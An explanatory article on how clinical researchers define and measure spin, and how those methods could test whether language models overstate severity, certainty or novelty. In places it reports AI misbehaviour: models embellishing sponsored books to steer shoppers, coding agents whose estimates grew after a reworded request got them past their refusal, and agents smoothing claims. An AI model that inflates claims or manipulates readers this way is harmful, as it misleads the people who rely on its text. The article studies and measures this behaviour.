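# Do language models overstate severity, certainty and novelty when users ask for impact?

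## What counts as inflating a claim

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a large body of human writing. *AI Deception* (2023) points out that this training rewards good prediction, which is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. The developers then train the model further to shape how it behaves, for instance towards answers that people rate as helpful. This stage is called post-training. The user steers the finished model with a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a draft to improve.

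Many prompts ask for impact, meaning that they ask the model to make a text more persuasive, alarming, urgent or important-sounding. For example, a press officer may want a study to sound important, or a security researcher may want a company to take a software flaw seriously. These requests are fine in themselves, since many important findings go unread because the text is dull. But a model can satisfy them by writing better or by claiming more, and someone who sees only the finished text often cannot tell which it did.

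### Severity, certainty and novelty

A mechanic overstates severity, or how serious something is, by telling a car's owner that it is a death trap when the brake pads have six months of wear left. A neighbour overstates certainty by saying that the roof leaks after seeing a damp patch on the ceiling, when a pipe might equally be the cause. A café overstates novelty by advertising the town's first sourdough pizza when a place two streets away has sold it for years.

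People easily confuse certainty with severity, and experts can fail to make the difference clear to their readers. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its class for established causes of cancer. The classification reflected how certain the agency was that processed meat causes cancer, but much of the public took it as a statement about how severe the risk was. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes the widespread alarm that followed largely to a failure to explain the difference between whether something can cause cancer and how much it raises the risk.

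Each dimension also has its own vocabulary. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, sorted the promotional adjectives in American medical grant applications by meaning, with "unprecedented", "groundbreaking" and "first" under novelty, and "alarming", "dire" and "devastating" under the gravity of the problem. They counted a use of an adjective as promotional if a writer could delete the word, or swap it for a neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence, and they listed the adjective if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. This is a good way to find words to check, but it doesn't settle whether they are inflated, because a word like "dire" is sometimes accurate.

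### The warranted claim

The warranted claim is the strongest statement that the available evidence supports. A claim is inflated if it goes beyond this in severity, certainty or novelty, and the further it goes, the more inflated it is. Inflation depends on the evidence available when the claim is made, so an inflated claim can still turn out to be true. For example, a neighbour who sees a damp ceiling and says the roof must have a hole has claimed too much, even if a roofer finds a hole the next week.

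Medicine has a worked-out recipe for phrasing warranted claims. Reviewers of medical studies use a system called GRADE to rate how far they can trust a body of evidence, on four levels from high to very low. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, attached standard wordings to those levels after a series of workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of whom produce or use such reviews. Nearly all who answered the question (84 of 85) agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence for it. Part of the resulting scheme looks like this:

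| Certainty of the evidence | Large effect | Small but important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X results in a slight reduction |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably results in a slight reduction |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may result in a slight reduction |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

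The columns differ in severity and the rows in certainty, so a text can increase one without increasing the other. Santesso and colleagues give the example of waiving fees for cataract surgery. In the studies, uptake nearly doubled (a risk ratio of 1.94), but the evidence was of low certainty and the plausible range ran from 1.14 to 3.31. This evidence supports the claim that waiving fees *may* increase uptake. Dropping "may" and writing "Waiving fees increases uptake" inflates the claim's certainty.

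Reviewers must still decide what counts as a large effect, which several survey respondents found hard. GRADE also doesn't cover novelty. How strong a novelty claim can be depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for earlier cases. "We found no earlier report" requires a search, and "the first ever" requires one thorough enough to have found an earlier case if it existed. A model working only from a user's draft has no basis for adding either claim.

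### Calibration, in numbers and in words

A statement is calibrated when its strength matches the strength of the evidence for it. This has an exact meaning when confidence is given as a number. About 80% of the statements someone makes with 80% confidence should be true. If only 60% are true, the speaker is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 95% are true, the speaker is underconfident by 15. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, sets the same target for a single answer. A model with a 0.667 chance of being right should put its confidence at 67%.

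Researchers usually summarise the gap as expected calibration error. They sort statements into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its statements that were true, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of statements in group $b$ and $N$ is the number overall. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports errors between 0.16 and 0.27 for the confidence that four models expressed verbally, which means large average gaps of 16 to 27 percentage points. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, the errors alone don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

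Most prose contains no percentages and conveys certainty through verbs instead. "The additive may cause headaches" leaves the question open, while "the study shows that the additive causes headaches" implies that good evidence has answered it. "Proves" leaves no room for doubt, and outside mathematics very few single studies justify it. Changing "may" to "shows" raises the certainty of a claim just as changing 40% to 90% does, though the change is harder to notice.

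Nobody can convert these words into numbers precisely, because, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes, people differ substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge. The order of the words is more reliable. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions and had them describe each one's likelihood on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and its certainty on a second scale. The researchers then counted contradictions, such as a model choosing "likely" for a lower probability and "unlikely" for a higher one. The models mostly gave the same answer when given the same input, but their words tracked the numbers poorly, and worse for certainty than for likelihood. Giving them the key statistics already calculated did not fix this, which suggests that the weak point is the step from number to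 word.

Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them. A bigger limitation for this question is that a model could describe everything one step too strongly and still keep its words in the right order. Detecting inflation therefore requires an outside reference for how strong the words should be.

### Four meanings of "more impact"

Suppose a company has sold 40,000 kettles. Twelve buyers have reported loose handles, and two of them suffered minor scalds. The engineers suspect a batch of bad screws but haven't confirmed it. An employee drafts the sentence "Certain units may exhibit an issue with handle retention, possibly relating to fasteners" and asks a model to give it more impact. The model could do any of four things.

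| What the request obtains | The sentence about the kettle |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording | "The handles on some of our kettles can come loose, possibly because of bad screws." |
| Selection of the strongest true points | "Loose handles on our kettles have scalded two people." |
| Stronger claims than the evidence supports | "Bad screws have made our kettles a grave danger to every household, a hazard no kettle has posed before." |
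| Invented facts | "An independent laboratory has confirmed that the screws fail within a month." |

Clearer wording doesn't make a claim less accurate, and it is probably all that many users want. The sentence about a grave danger is inflated on all three dimensions. It overstates the severity of two minor scalds, presents the suspected cause as established, and claims novelty without any support. A reader with the company's file could still see the inflation, because the underlying evidence is unchanged. Citing the laboratory is worse in that respect, because it adds evidence that does not exist.

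*Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes similar distinctions among the ways a text can disregard the truth. "Unverified claims" are confident assertions without support, "paltering" is the use of true statements to mislead, and "empty rhetoric" is fluent language with no content. The sentence "This is a wake-up call for kettle safety" would give the employee empty rhetoric. Empty rhetoric can be irritating without inflating a claim, although a reader may well take "wake-up call" as a statement about severity.

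The distinction between strengthening and inventing matters because models do far more strengthening, which a check for invented facts would miss. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, instructed five models to steer shoppers towards randomly selected "sponsored" books. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of the sponsored books than in those of the others, and embellishment appeared 43 points more often. The difference for outright fabrication was 3 points.

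When a user openly asks for advocacy, both the user and the model know that the text does not state the model's own view. Whether the model may make stronger claims in that case is a question about honesty, and it can wait until it is clear how much models inflate claims.

### How true sentences mislead

It is hard to say whether selecting the strongest true points counts as inflating a claim. A safety notice might properly open with the true statement "Loose handles on our kettles have scalded two people." But a reader who learns nothing else will not guess that the other 39,988 buyers reported no loose handle.

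Santesso and colleagues describe a treatment that lowers the risk of hip fracture by 16%. If 20 in 1,000 older people would otherwise break a hip in a year, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If 200 in 1,000 would, it prevents 32. "Cuts hip fractures by 16%" is accurate in both cases, and a writer who wants impact will be tempted to leave out the starting risk.

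*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) isolated the effect of emphasis by giving each of 12 model set-ups the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asking for a summary. One version of the prompt was neutral; the other added an institutional goal, such as raising enrolment in a health insurance plan. The models dropped hardly any facts. Adverse facts appeared 99.6% of the time under the neutral prompt and 98.5% under the goal. But with the goal, the models put the favourable facts earlier and used warmer wording. In the insurance example, the family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net".

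A summary may inflate a claim even if each fact survives. Giannouris and colleagues asked two readers, who did not know which summary came from which prompt, to pick the one that gave a more favourable impression than the full evidence warranted. The readers chose the goal-driven summary in 28 of 50 judgements on the 25 pairs that had scored highest for distortion, and in 7 of 50 on the 25 lowest-scoring pairs. The gap was narrower when they judged which summary would more readily move someone to act, with 40 of 50 choosing the goal-driven summary in the highest-scoring pairs and 25 of 50 in the lowest. Two readers is a small sample, but the result supports treating persuasiveness and inflation as different things, since a text can push readers towards a choice and still leave them with an accurate picture. It also means that checking each sentence is not enough, because readers may infer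 an inflated claim that no sentence states.

The order of a text can inflate a claim without anyone intending it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, held focus groups about health answers from language models with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for such information. The resulting list of faults separates exaggeration, which covers overstated severity, benefits or risks, from wrong prioritisation. Participants noticed that the lists models habitually produce look like rankings even when the items haven't been ranked.

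The law already treats literal truth and misleading impressions separately. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic analysis, observes that perjury can depend on a literal falsehood, while consumer protection law recognises that a seller can mislead through omission or selective emphasis. The same analysis contains an argument that inflation might not matter much, because rational readers discount a predictable bias, as people do with "world-famous" on a restaurant sign. This holds only if readers know the bias exists and roughly how large it is. Someone reading a model's text usually hasn't seen the prompt, so they don't know how much to discount the claims.

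### Understatement and heavy hedging

If calibration means matching words to evidence, a claim can also be miscalibrated by being too weak. "A few customers have mentioned some looseness in the handle" hides the scalds as much as "a grave danger" exaggerates them. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave. It says a model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It calls deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts it as a breach of honesty.

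Writers sometimes state a claim with less certainty than their source does. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared news reports with the abstracts of the papers they covered and found that the reports expressed the same findings with less certainty. This goes against the common view that journalists exaggerate, and it is a reason not to assume that every rewrite for a wider audience inflates the claims.

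Hedges are useful only if they appear on the claims that are more likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers it examined had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so a hedge did carry some information, but a reader who relied on it would have missed most of the errors. Adding "may" to every sentence would make matters worse, because readers could no longer use it to tell which claims are less certain.

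In the bookshop experiment, the tactics most strongly associated with a customer choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link is a correlation, but it suggests that a model can make one thing look better by underselling its rivals. Counting superlatives would not detect this. A fair test of a request for impact therefore has to record understatement as well as overstatement, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by hedging everything.

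### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of study covers all of this. Clinical researchers have long counted spin, which is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. Their definitions are the most careful, but they developed them for human authors. In tests where models summarise published studies, a reader can check each summary against the study, but these tests mainly show how models write when nobody has asked for impact. Counts of promotional words in research writing cover enormous amounts of text and show how claims of novelty spread, but they cannot establish whether any particular use of "novel" was justified.

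Experiments that instruct models to persuade come closest to a real request for impact, and comparison with a neutral version of the same prompt shows what the instruction changed. Comparing models' severity ratings with expert labels shows the direction and size of the error, but only for severity. In training experiments, researchers can test whether rewarding a model for approval, sales or votes causes inflation.

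## How clinical researchers define and count spin

Clinical trials are a good place to look for inflated claims because a trial's plan and figures largely determine which conclusions are justified. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the treatment. Before the trial begins, the researchers should name a primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment.

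Suppose 100 people with insomnia take either a herbal capsule or an identical dummy pill for eight weeks, and the primary outcome is how long they sleep. The capsule group sleeps 6 minutes longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 minutes less to 37 minutes more. The interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, includes zero, so the result is statistically nonsignificant. If the capsule did nothing, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 70% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant only if its p-value is below 5%.

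After a nonsignificant result, researchers can claim only that the trial did not show that the capsule lengthens sleep. The result doesn't show that the capsule is useless, since an extra half-hour of sleep would also fit the data.

Naming the outcome in advance matters because a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a significant result on each thing the researchers measure. With 20 independent measurements, researchers who choose their outcome afterwards have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one significant result to report.

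### The 2010 definition

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) was the first systematic count of spin. It defined spin as the use of "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" to present a treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or to distract readers from that outcome. Later work on other kinds of study introduced the looser definition in the previous section, which doesn't require a nonsignificant primary outcome.

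The most familiar strategy is to emphasise some other result that was significant, and every sentence in such a report may be true. If the people on the capsule rated themselves as more alert in the morning, which was a secondary outcome, the authors could lead with that. They could also report a subgroup in which the capsule seemed to work, or analyse only the people who took every dose. Or they could point out that the capsule group slept 40 minutes longer than before the trial, even though the dummy-pill group's sleep increased by 34 minutes.

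Authors can also treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments are equally good. In *Study Design and Quality of Reporting of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Le Fourn and colleagues (2013) found a clear case among trials of drugs for chronic hives. The trial found no significant difference between emedastine and an established drug, loratadine, and its authors concluded that emedastine was "at least as effective". But a trial can miss a real difference because it is too small, so a nonsignificant result does not prove that treatments are equal. Authors make the same mistake when they declare a drug safe because a rise in side effects was not significant.

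The remaining strategy is to stress the benefit despite the failed primary outcome, for example by calling the capsule "a promising treatment for insomnia". Only some authors who do this mention the failed outcome.

### A broader classification

The 2010 scheme applies only to trials that found no statistically significant effect on their primary outcome. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, developed a broader scheme for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often pool their results. Their scheme has 39 types of spin in three groups.

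Misleading reporting leaves out or obscures information that readers need. One review of a device for monitoring anaesthesia included 36 trials, but its abstract did not mention that only 8 contributed to the main pooled result.

Misleading interpretation means drawing a conclusion that the results don't support. A review of albumin, a protein that doctors give to seriously ill patients by drip, concluded that it "is a safe treatment". The pooled risk of death was 1.11 times as high with albumin as with the alternative, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.28. For patients with burns, the ratio was 1.76, and the interval extended to 2.78. The review could not establish that albumin was safe because its data didn't rule out almost three times as many deaths among patients with burns.

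Inappropriate extrapolation means applying a result beyond what the researchers studied. For example, a review of a whole class of psoriasis drugs ended with a conclusion about the efficacy of one of them. Inappropriate extrapolation also includes overgeneralisation, which is claiming that a result holds for more people, conditions or times than the study covered, and treating an improvement in a laboratory marker as an improvement in the disease.

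The albumin conclusion overstates certainty. Other types of spin on the list overstate the size of an effect, for example by quoting a relative reduction when the absolute one is small, as in the earlier hip fracture example. None of the 39 types concerns novelty, but Boutron and Ravaud (2018) discuss it under the heading of rhetoric in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*. In their experience, researchers typically call the disease they study a "critical public health priority", criticize earlier work and claim to be the first to show something. The checklists used in audits mostly omit such phrases, so counts of spin in medicine provide very little information about inflated novelty.

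Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 people to rank the 21 types of spin that can occur in an abstract by how much damage they do. Nearly all the participants were editors or methods specialists at Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. They ranked unsupported recommendations for clinical practice, which doctors might act on, as the most damaging, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting. However, they were ranking short descriptions rather than real abstracts, and only about a quarter of the people invited took part.

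### Grading extent and level

Raters who follow the 2010 method check each section of a report for spin. They grade its extent by which sections contain it, and its level by what the authors admit in their conclusions. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019), Khan, Lateef and colleagues graded 93 trials from six leading journals, all with nonsignificant primary outcomes. Spin affected both the results and the conclusions in 26 of the 93 abstracts, and all three main-text sections (results, discussion and conclusions) in 18 reports.

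The levels work as follows, with the invented capsule trial as the example.

| Level of spin | What the authors admit | A conclusion at this level |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nothing | "The capsule makes people with insomnia more alert in the morning." |
| Moderate | Uncertainty or the need for more trials, but not the failed primary outcome | "The capsule may make people with insomnia more alert in the morning." |
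| Low | The failed primary outcome, or both uncertainty and the need for more trials | "The capsule did not significantly lengthen sleep, but it made people more alert in the morning." |

Khan and colleagues found mostly low-level spin in conclusions. In the main texts, they graded 36 conclusions as low, 5 as moderate and 8 as high. High-level spin is more common in other fields. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) combined the audits that had used this scale and found high-level spin in the conclusions of 141 of 474 abstracts (30%) and 75 of 346 main texts (22%). Authors seem to be more candid in the body of an article than in the abstract, which is a problem because many doctors read only the abstract.

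Oddly, the scale measures what the authors concede, not how far their claim goes beyond the evidence. "The capsule did not significantly lengthen sleep, but it will transform the lives of people with insomnia" would count as low-level spin. Yavchitz and colleagues make a related point about their own ranking, noting that the severity of spin also depends on how far the authors depart from a fair account and how that affects patients. For example, hiding a drug's effects on the heart is worse than hiding nausea.

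Not all teams apply the scale in the same way. Chow, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, graded conclusions by whether the trial authors acknowledged the failed outcome and called for more research, without a separate criterion for uncertainty. The same conclusion may therefore be rated "moderate" in one audit and "high" in another.

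### How well raters agree

Spin is a matter of judgement, so most audits have two people rate each report independently. They usually summarise the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of reports on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater finds spin in half the reports, the raters would agree on 50% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.7.

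Khan and colleagues obtained kappas between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the section. Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013) obtained 0.62 to 0.76 in *“Spin” in wound care research*, an audit of treatments for leg, foot and pressure ulcers, and needed a third reader to settle only three disagreements. These figures are respectable for a judgement of this kind, but if each rater finds spin in half the reports, a kappa of 0.62 means they disagree on about one report in five.

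Kappa also slightly overstates the method's reliability. The two raters in an audit have usually practised on the same form and discussed the same borderline cases, so their agreement shows that a team can apply its own standard consistently. Another team might consistently apply a stricter one, and automatic spin detectors trained on such ratings will learn whichever standard the raters used. Raters can also be swayed by what they know about a study. Of the 34 audits that Chiu and colleagues examined for this, only two hid the authors, funder or journal from the raters.

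Judgments of spin can occasionally be checked against an outside reference. Chiu and colleagues describe a comparison of published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US drug regulator's reviews of the same 16 trials. Three of the trials had been published with spin, and the regulator had judged their results questionable or negative. Because the regulator had seen the underlying data, agreement with it is better evidence than agreement between two readers of the article, but three trials are very few.

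### How common spin is

In the first audit, Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. Of these 72 reports, 42 (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusions, 36 (50%) in the main text's conclusions, and 13 (18%) in the title.

Most later audits covered a single field. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined acupuncture, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examined children's dentistry. Two teams adapted the method to noninferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Both looked at trials that had failed to show this. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of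 Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, 2013) covered HIV drugs, and *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) covered cancer treatments.

| Audit | Field | Where the raters looked | Reports with spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | All fields | Conclusions of the abstract | 42 of 72 (58%) |
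| Won and colleagues | Acupuncture | Conclusions of the abstract | 44 of 78 (56%) |
| Khan and colleagues | Heart disease | Whole abstract | 53 of 93 (57%) |
| Guo and colleagues | Children's dentistry | Whole abstract | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Lockyer and colleagues | Wound care | Main text | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Le Fourn and colleagues | Chronic hives | Discussion and conclusions | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Chow and colleagues | Obstetrics and gynaecology | Abstract and main text | 31 of 59 (53%) |
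| Hernandez and colleagues | HIV (noninferiority) | Abstract and main text | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Ito and colleagues | Cancer (noninferiority) | Abstract and main text | 39 of 52 (75%) |

Every trial in the table had missed its primary outcome, which is when authors have most reason to spin, so these are not rates for medical research as a whole. Chiu and colleagues report that the median share of abstracts with spin was 61% in audits restricted to such trials and 16% in trial audits without that restriction, although the second median is based on only two figures.

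The table is also a poor basis for ranking the fields. Much of the variation comes from which sections the raters read, and some of the rest comes from what they counted as spin. In the 72 reports from 2006, the rate ranges from 18% to 58% depending on the section. Chow and colleagues did not count a significant secondary result as spin if the authors had clearly reported the failed primary outcome and did not try to overshadow it, which probably helps to explain their low figure. Among the studies that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the lowest rate was 10%, in an audit of lung cancer trials that counted only abstracts whose conclusions disagreed with the results. The highest was ten out of ten, in an audit of implanted defibrillator trials that also counted omissions, such as not mentioning that patients in ordinary practice would probably benefit less.

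Spin also depends on the type of study. In studies without randomisation, the usual problem is causal language. Authors write that a treatment "increases" something when they have only found an association, as in 53% of the abstracts in one sample of 128. Researchers often run noninferiority trials on treatments they expect to be safer, so if the trial fails, they can emphasise safety instead, as about one in ten did in the cancer audit. Some of the samples are very small. The 10 out of 12 for chronic hives is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Across the audits, however, spin consistently appears in more than half of the reports of trials that missed their primary outcome.

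There is little good evidence that industry funding explains spin. In wound care, 8 of 9 industry-funded abstracts had spin in their conclusions, against 6 of 10 with non-profit funding, but Ito and colleagues found more spin in cancer trials without commercial funding. When Chiu and colleagues pooled seven audits covering 1,110 studies, industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin as the others, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. The only factor that several studies linked to spin was a nonsignificant primary outcome.

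### What spin does to readers

In 2014, Boutron and colleagues tested whether expert readers see through spin, in a randomised trial that Boutron and Ravaud describe. The researchers took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had nonsignificant primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each one to remove the spin. Then 300 people who had run or written up trials each read an original or rewritten abstract and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

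Readers of the spun versions rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The effect is small, and the interval only just excludes zero. But both versions described the same trials, so the wording must have made the difference, even among readers who knew how trials work. Chiu and colleagues report that these readers also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, yet were more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points. Their doubts about the methods evidently did not stop them from overrating the treatment. Researchers have since given spun abstracts to language models.

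Chiu and colleagues searched the literature in 2016 and found only this randomised trial of spin's effect on readers. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to patients and caregivers, who read news stories about drug studies.

Most people learn about medical research from the news, and the spin there often starts with the researchers. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) followed trials from the journal article to the press release to the news. They began with 498 press releases from EurekAlert!, an online service that distributes research news to journalists. According to Boutron and Ravaud, spin in the press releases and news coverage was related to spin in the articles' abstracts, and readers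 who relied on the press release or the coverage alone could form too favourable a view of the treatment. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared exaggeration in university press releases with exaggeration in health news.

Studies like these are observational, so they can't show that a spun press release caused a spun news story. The journalist may have read the abstract too, or everyone who writes about an exciting topic may be tempted to spin it. The studies do help make sense of the earlier finding that news reports state results with less certainty than the abstracts they cover, since a journalist can add "may" to every sentence and still repeat the authors' choice of which result to discuss.

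### What the method misses

The 2010 method depends on authors naming a primary outcome and sticking to it, and many do neither. In wound care, Lockyer and colleagues found that 43 of 132 trial reports did not specify a primary outcome, so they could not fully apply the standard checklist to them. These reports still contained spin. Of the 43 abstracts, 37 claimed a benefit from the treatment. Only 12 abstracts mentioned a nonsignificant result, although 32 of the main texts reported at least one. In acupuncture, Won and colleagues could not identify a primary outcome in 153 of 322 reports.

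Some authors name a primary outcome and then change it. Won and colleagues compared 64 published trials with the plans their authors had publicly registered around the start of the trial. In 25 of them the published primary outcome differed from the registered one, and in 15 of those 25 the change favoured a significant result. An auditor who sees only the article will take such a trial for a success and leave it out of the count of spin. When an article names no primary outcome, Guo and colleagues use the outcome behind its calculation of how many patients it needed, failing that the one in the trial register, and failing that the main stated objective. But when the article does name a primary outcome, they accept it, even if the authors switched.

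Reports of successful trials can also contain spin, but the 2010 method doesn't cover these trials. Boutron and Ravaud cite a review of 51 trials of complex interventions, such as packages of care for older people, with significant but small effects. In about half of the reports, the authors interpreted these effects without caution. In one study, the intervention reduced a risk by 5%, and the authors concluded that such programmes "can help elderly people to live safely and independently". The effect was real, so their certainty was justified, but they overstated its importance.

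A more basic limitation is that clinical definitions of spin cover only reporting that favors the treatment. Yavchitz and colleagues deliberately left out reporting that understates a treatment's benefits or overstates its harms, partly because earlier studies had left it out too. That makes sense if the worry is that doctors will prescribe useless drugs, but it is a serious gap for studying requests for impact. Someone who asks a model to make a safety warning more alarming is asking for a kind of overstatement that these checklists don't cover.

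The definition also does not cover intent, and probably can't. Boutron and Ravaud consider it almost impossible to tell whether an author misunderstood the statistics, copied what everyone else writes, fooled themselves or set out to mislead. Direct evidence is rare. Chiu and colleagues quote an internal email about a drug company's unwelcome data. Its subject line was "spinning Serpell", after the lead investigator, and its writer asked how to make the picture "sound better than it looks on the graphs". Without such evidence, an audit can establish that a report misleads but not why, so it offers little guidance on whether to teach authors more statistics or to change what journals reward. Leaving out intent does, however, let raters apply the definition to a language model's text without first deciding whether the model has motives.

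## Adapting the clinical method to model outputs

An auditor of clinical trials can read only the report the authors wrote, and nobody knows how they would have described the same results with nothing to gain. A researcher can make the missing comparison with a language model by giving it the same evidence several times and changing only the instruction. Any consistent difference between the texts is then due to the instruction.

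### The paired comparison

The test begins with an evidence record, a short document with all the facts the model may use. For a trial, it would give the result for every outcome, including the disappointing ones, and list any earlier trials so that raters can check claims of novelty. The record should contain finished results instead of raw data, because a model that runs its own analysis can change the evidence as well as the wording. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results. When the researchers reworded the request to be about the bounds of uncertainty, the agents searched through different analyses and their estimates grew.

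Before any model receives the record, people who know the subject write down which claims it supports and how strongly. If they do this after reading the outputs, a fluent summary may shift their view of what the evidence supports.

The researcher then requests the same text under four instructions. The neutral one might be "Summarise this study in 100 words for a general reader." The others each add a sentence to it:

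- **Accuracy:** "State nothing more strongly than the evidence supports."
- **Persuasion:** "Make the findings as persuasive as you can."
- **Alarm:** "Make readers feel how urgent this is."

The accuracy instruction shows whether the model can avoid exaggerating when asked. The alarm instruction tests for overstated harm. A model's answers vary between runs, so each instruction needs several runs.

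Next, someone splits each text into separate claims and matches them across texts. "The calls cut admissions by a striking 17%" contains one claim about cause and another about the size of the effect. Matching is difficult. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022), annotators judged whether sentences from papers and news stories described the same finding. A standard similarity program gave a score of 0.88 out of 1 to two sentences that the annotators considered completely different findings, probably because both mentioned the sweetener erythritol and belly fat. It gave 0.38 to a pair that the annotators considered mostly the same. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.52 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

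Raters then judge how strong each claim is without knowing which instruction produced it. An excited style would often reveal the instruction, so it helps to show raters single claims in shuffled order. But this hides slant that comes from order and emphasis, which Giannouris and colleagues found in summaries that kept nearly every fact. Raters should also read some of the texts whole and write down what they would conclude from them.

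The last step is to compare the texts within each record. Some evidence is more likely to be exaggerated, and comparing two texts about the same trial removes that difference.

### Which kinds of spin carry over

Most of the clinical categories have an obvious counterpart in a model's text. The exceptions involve choices trial authors make before writing.

| Spin in a trial report | Counterpart in a model's text |
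|---|---|
| Leaving the failed primary outcome out of the conclusions | Leaving an unfavourable result out of the summary |
| Leading with a significant secondary outcome or subgroup | Opening with the most favourable result in the record |
| Treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of safety or equal benefit | The same |
| Causal language for an association | Turning "is linked to" into "causes" |
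| Quoting only the relative reduction in risk | The same |
| Extending a result to patients the trial did not include | Dropping the conditions under which a result holds |
| A misleading title | A misleading headline, email subject line or opening sentence |
| Changing the primary outcome during the trial | None, if the record names the primary outcome |
| Analysing only the patients who took every dose | None, if the record fixes the analysis |

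Several of these counterparts already have names. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examined models that search the literature and write up what they find. It uses "scope expansion" for claims that omit the limits of the original result, and "premature closure" for conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves". It also describes models combining several supported results into a conclusion that none of them supports, which a sentence-by-sentence check could miss. Smoothing was more pronounced when agents were asked which of two approaches was more promising, because they dropped qualifications to justify their choice. These agents were not asked for impact, but the question presupposed that one approach was more promising.

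Some faults in model outputs have no clinical counterpart. Clinical raters mostly compare a report's words with its own figures, so they would accept an invented figure as evidence. A checklist for models must include items for invented facts, as well as for the inflated novelty, exaggerated danger and understated benefits that clinical checklists omit.

### Scoring a claim

Raters need a scale. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) used one with four levels, taken from earlier work on causal claims. The examples here are about weekly phone calls from a nurse.

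| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "The calls made no difference to hospital admissions." |
| 1 | Correlation | "The calls were associated with fewer admissions." |
| 2 | Possible cause | "The calls may reduce admissions." |
| 3 | Definite cause | "The calls reduce admissions." |

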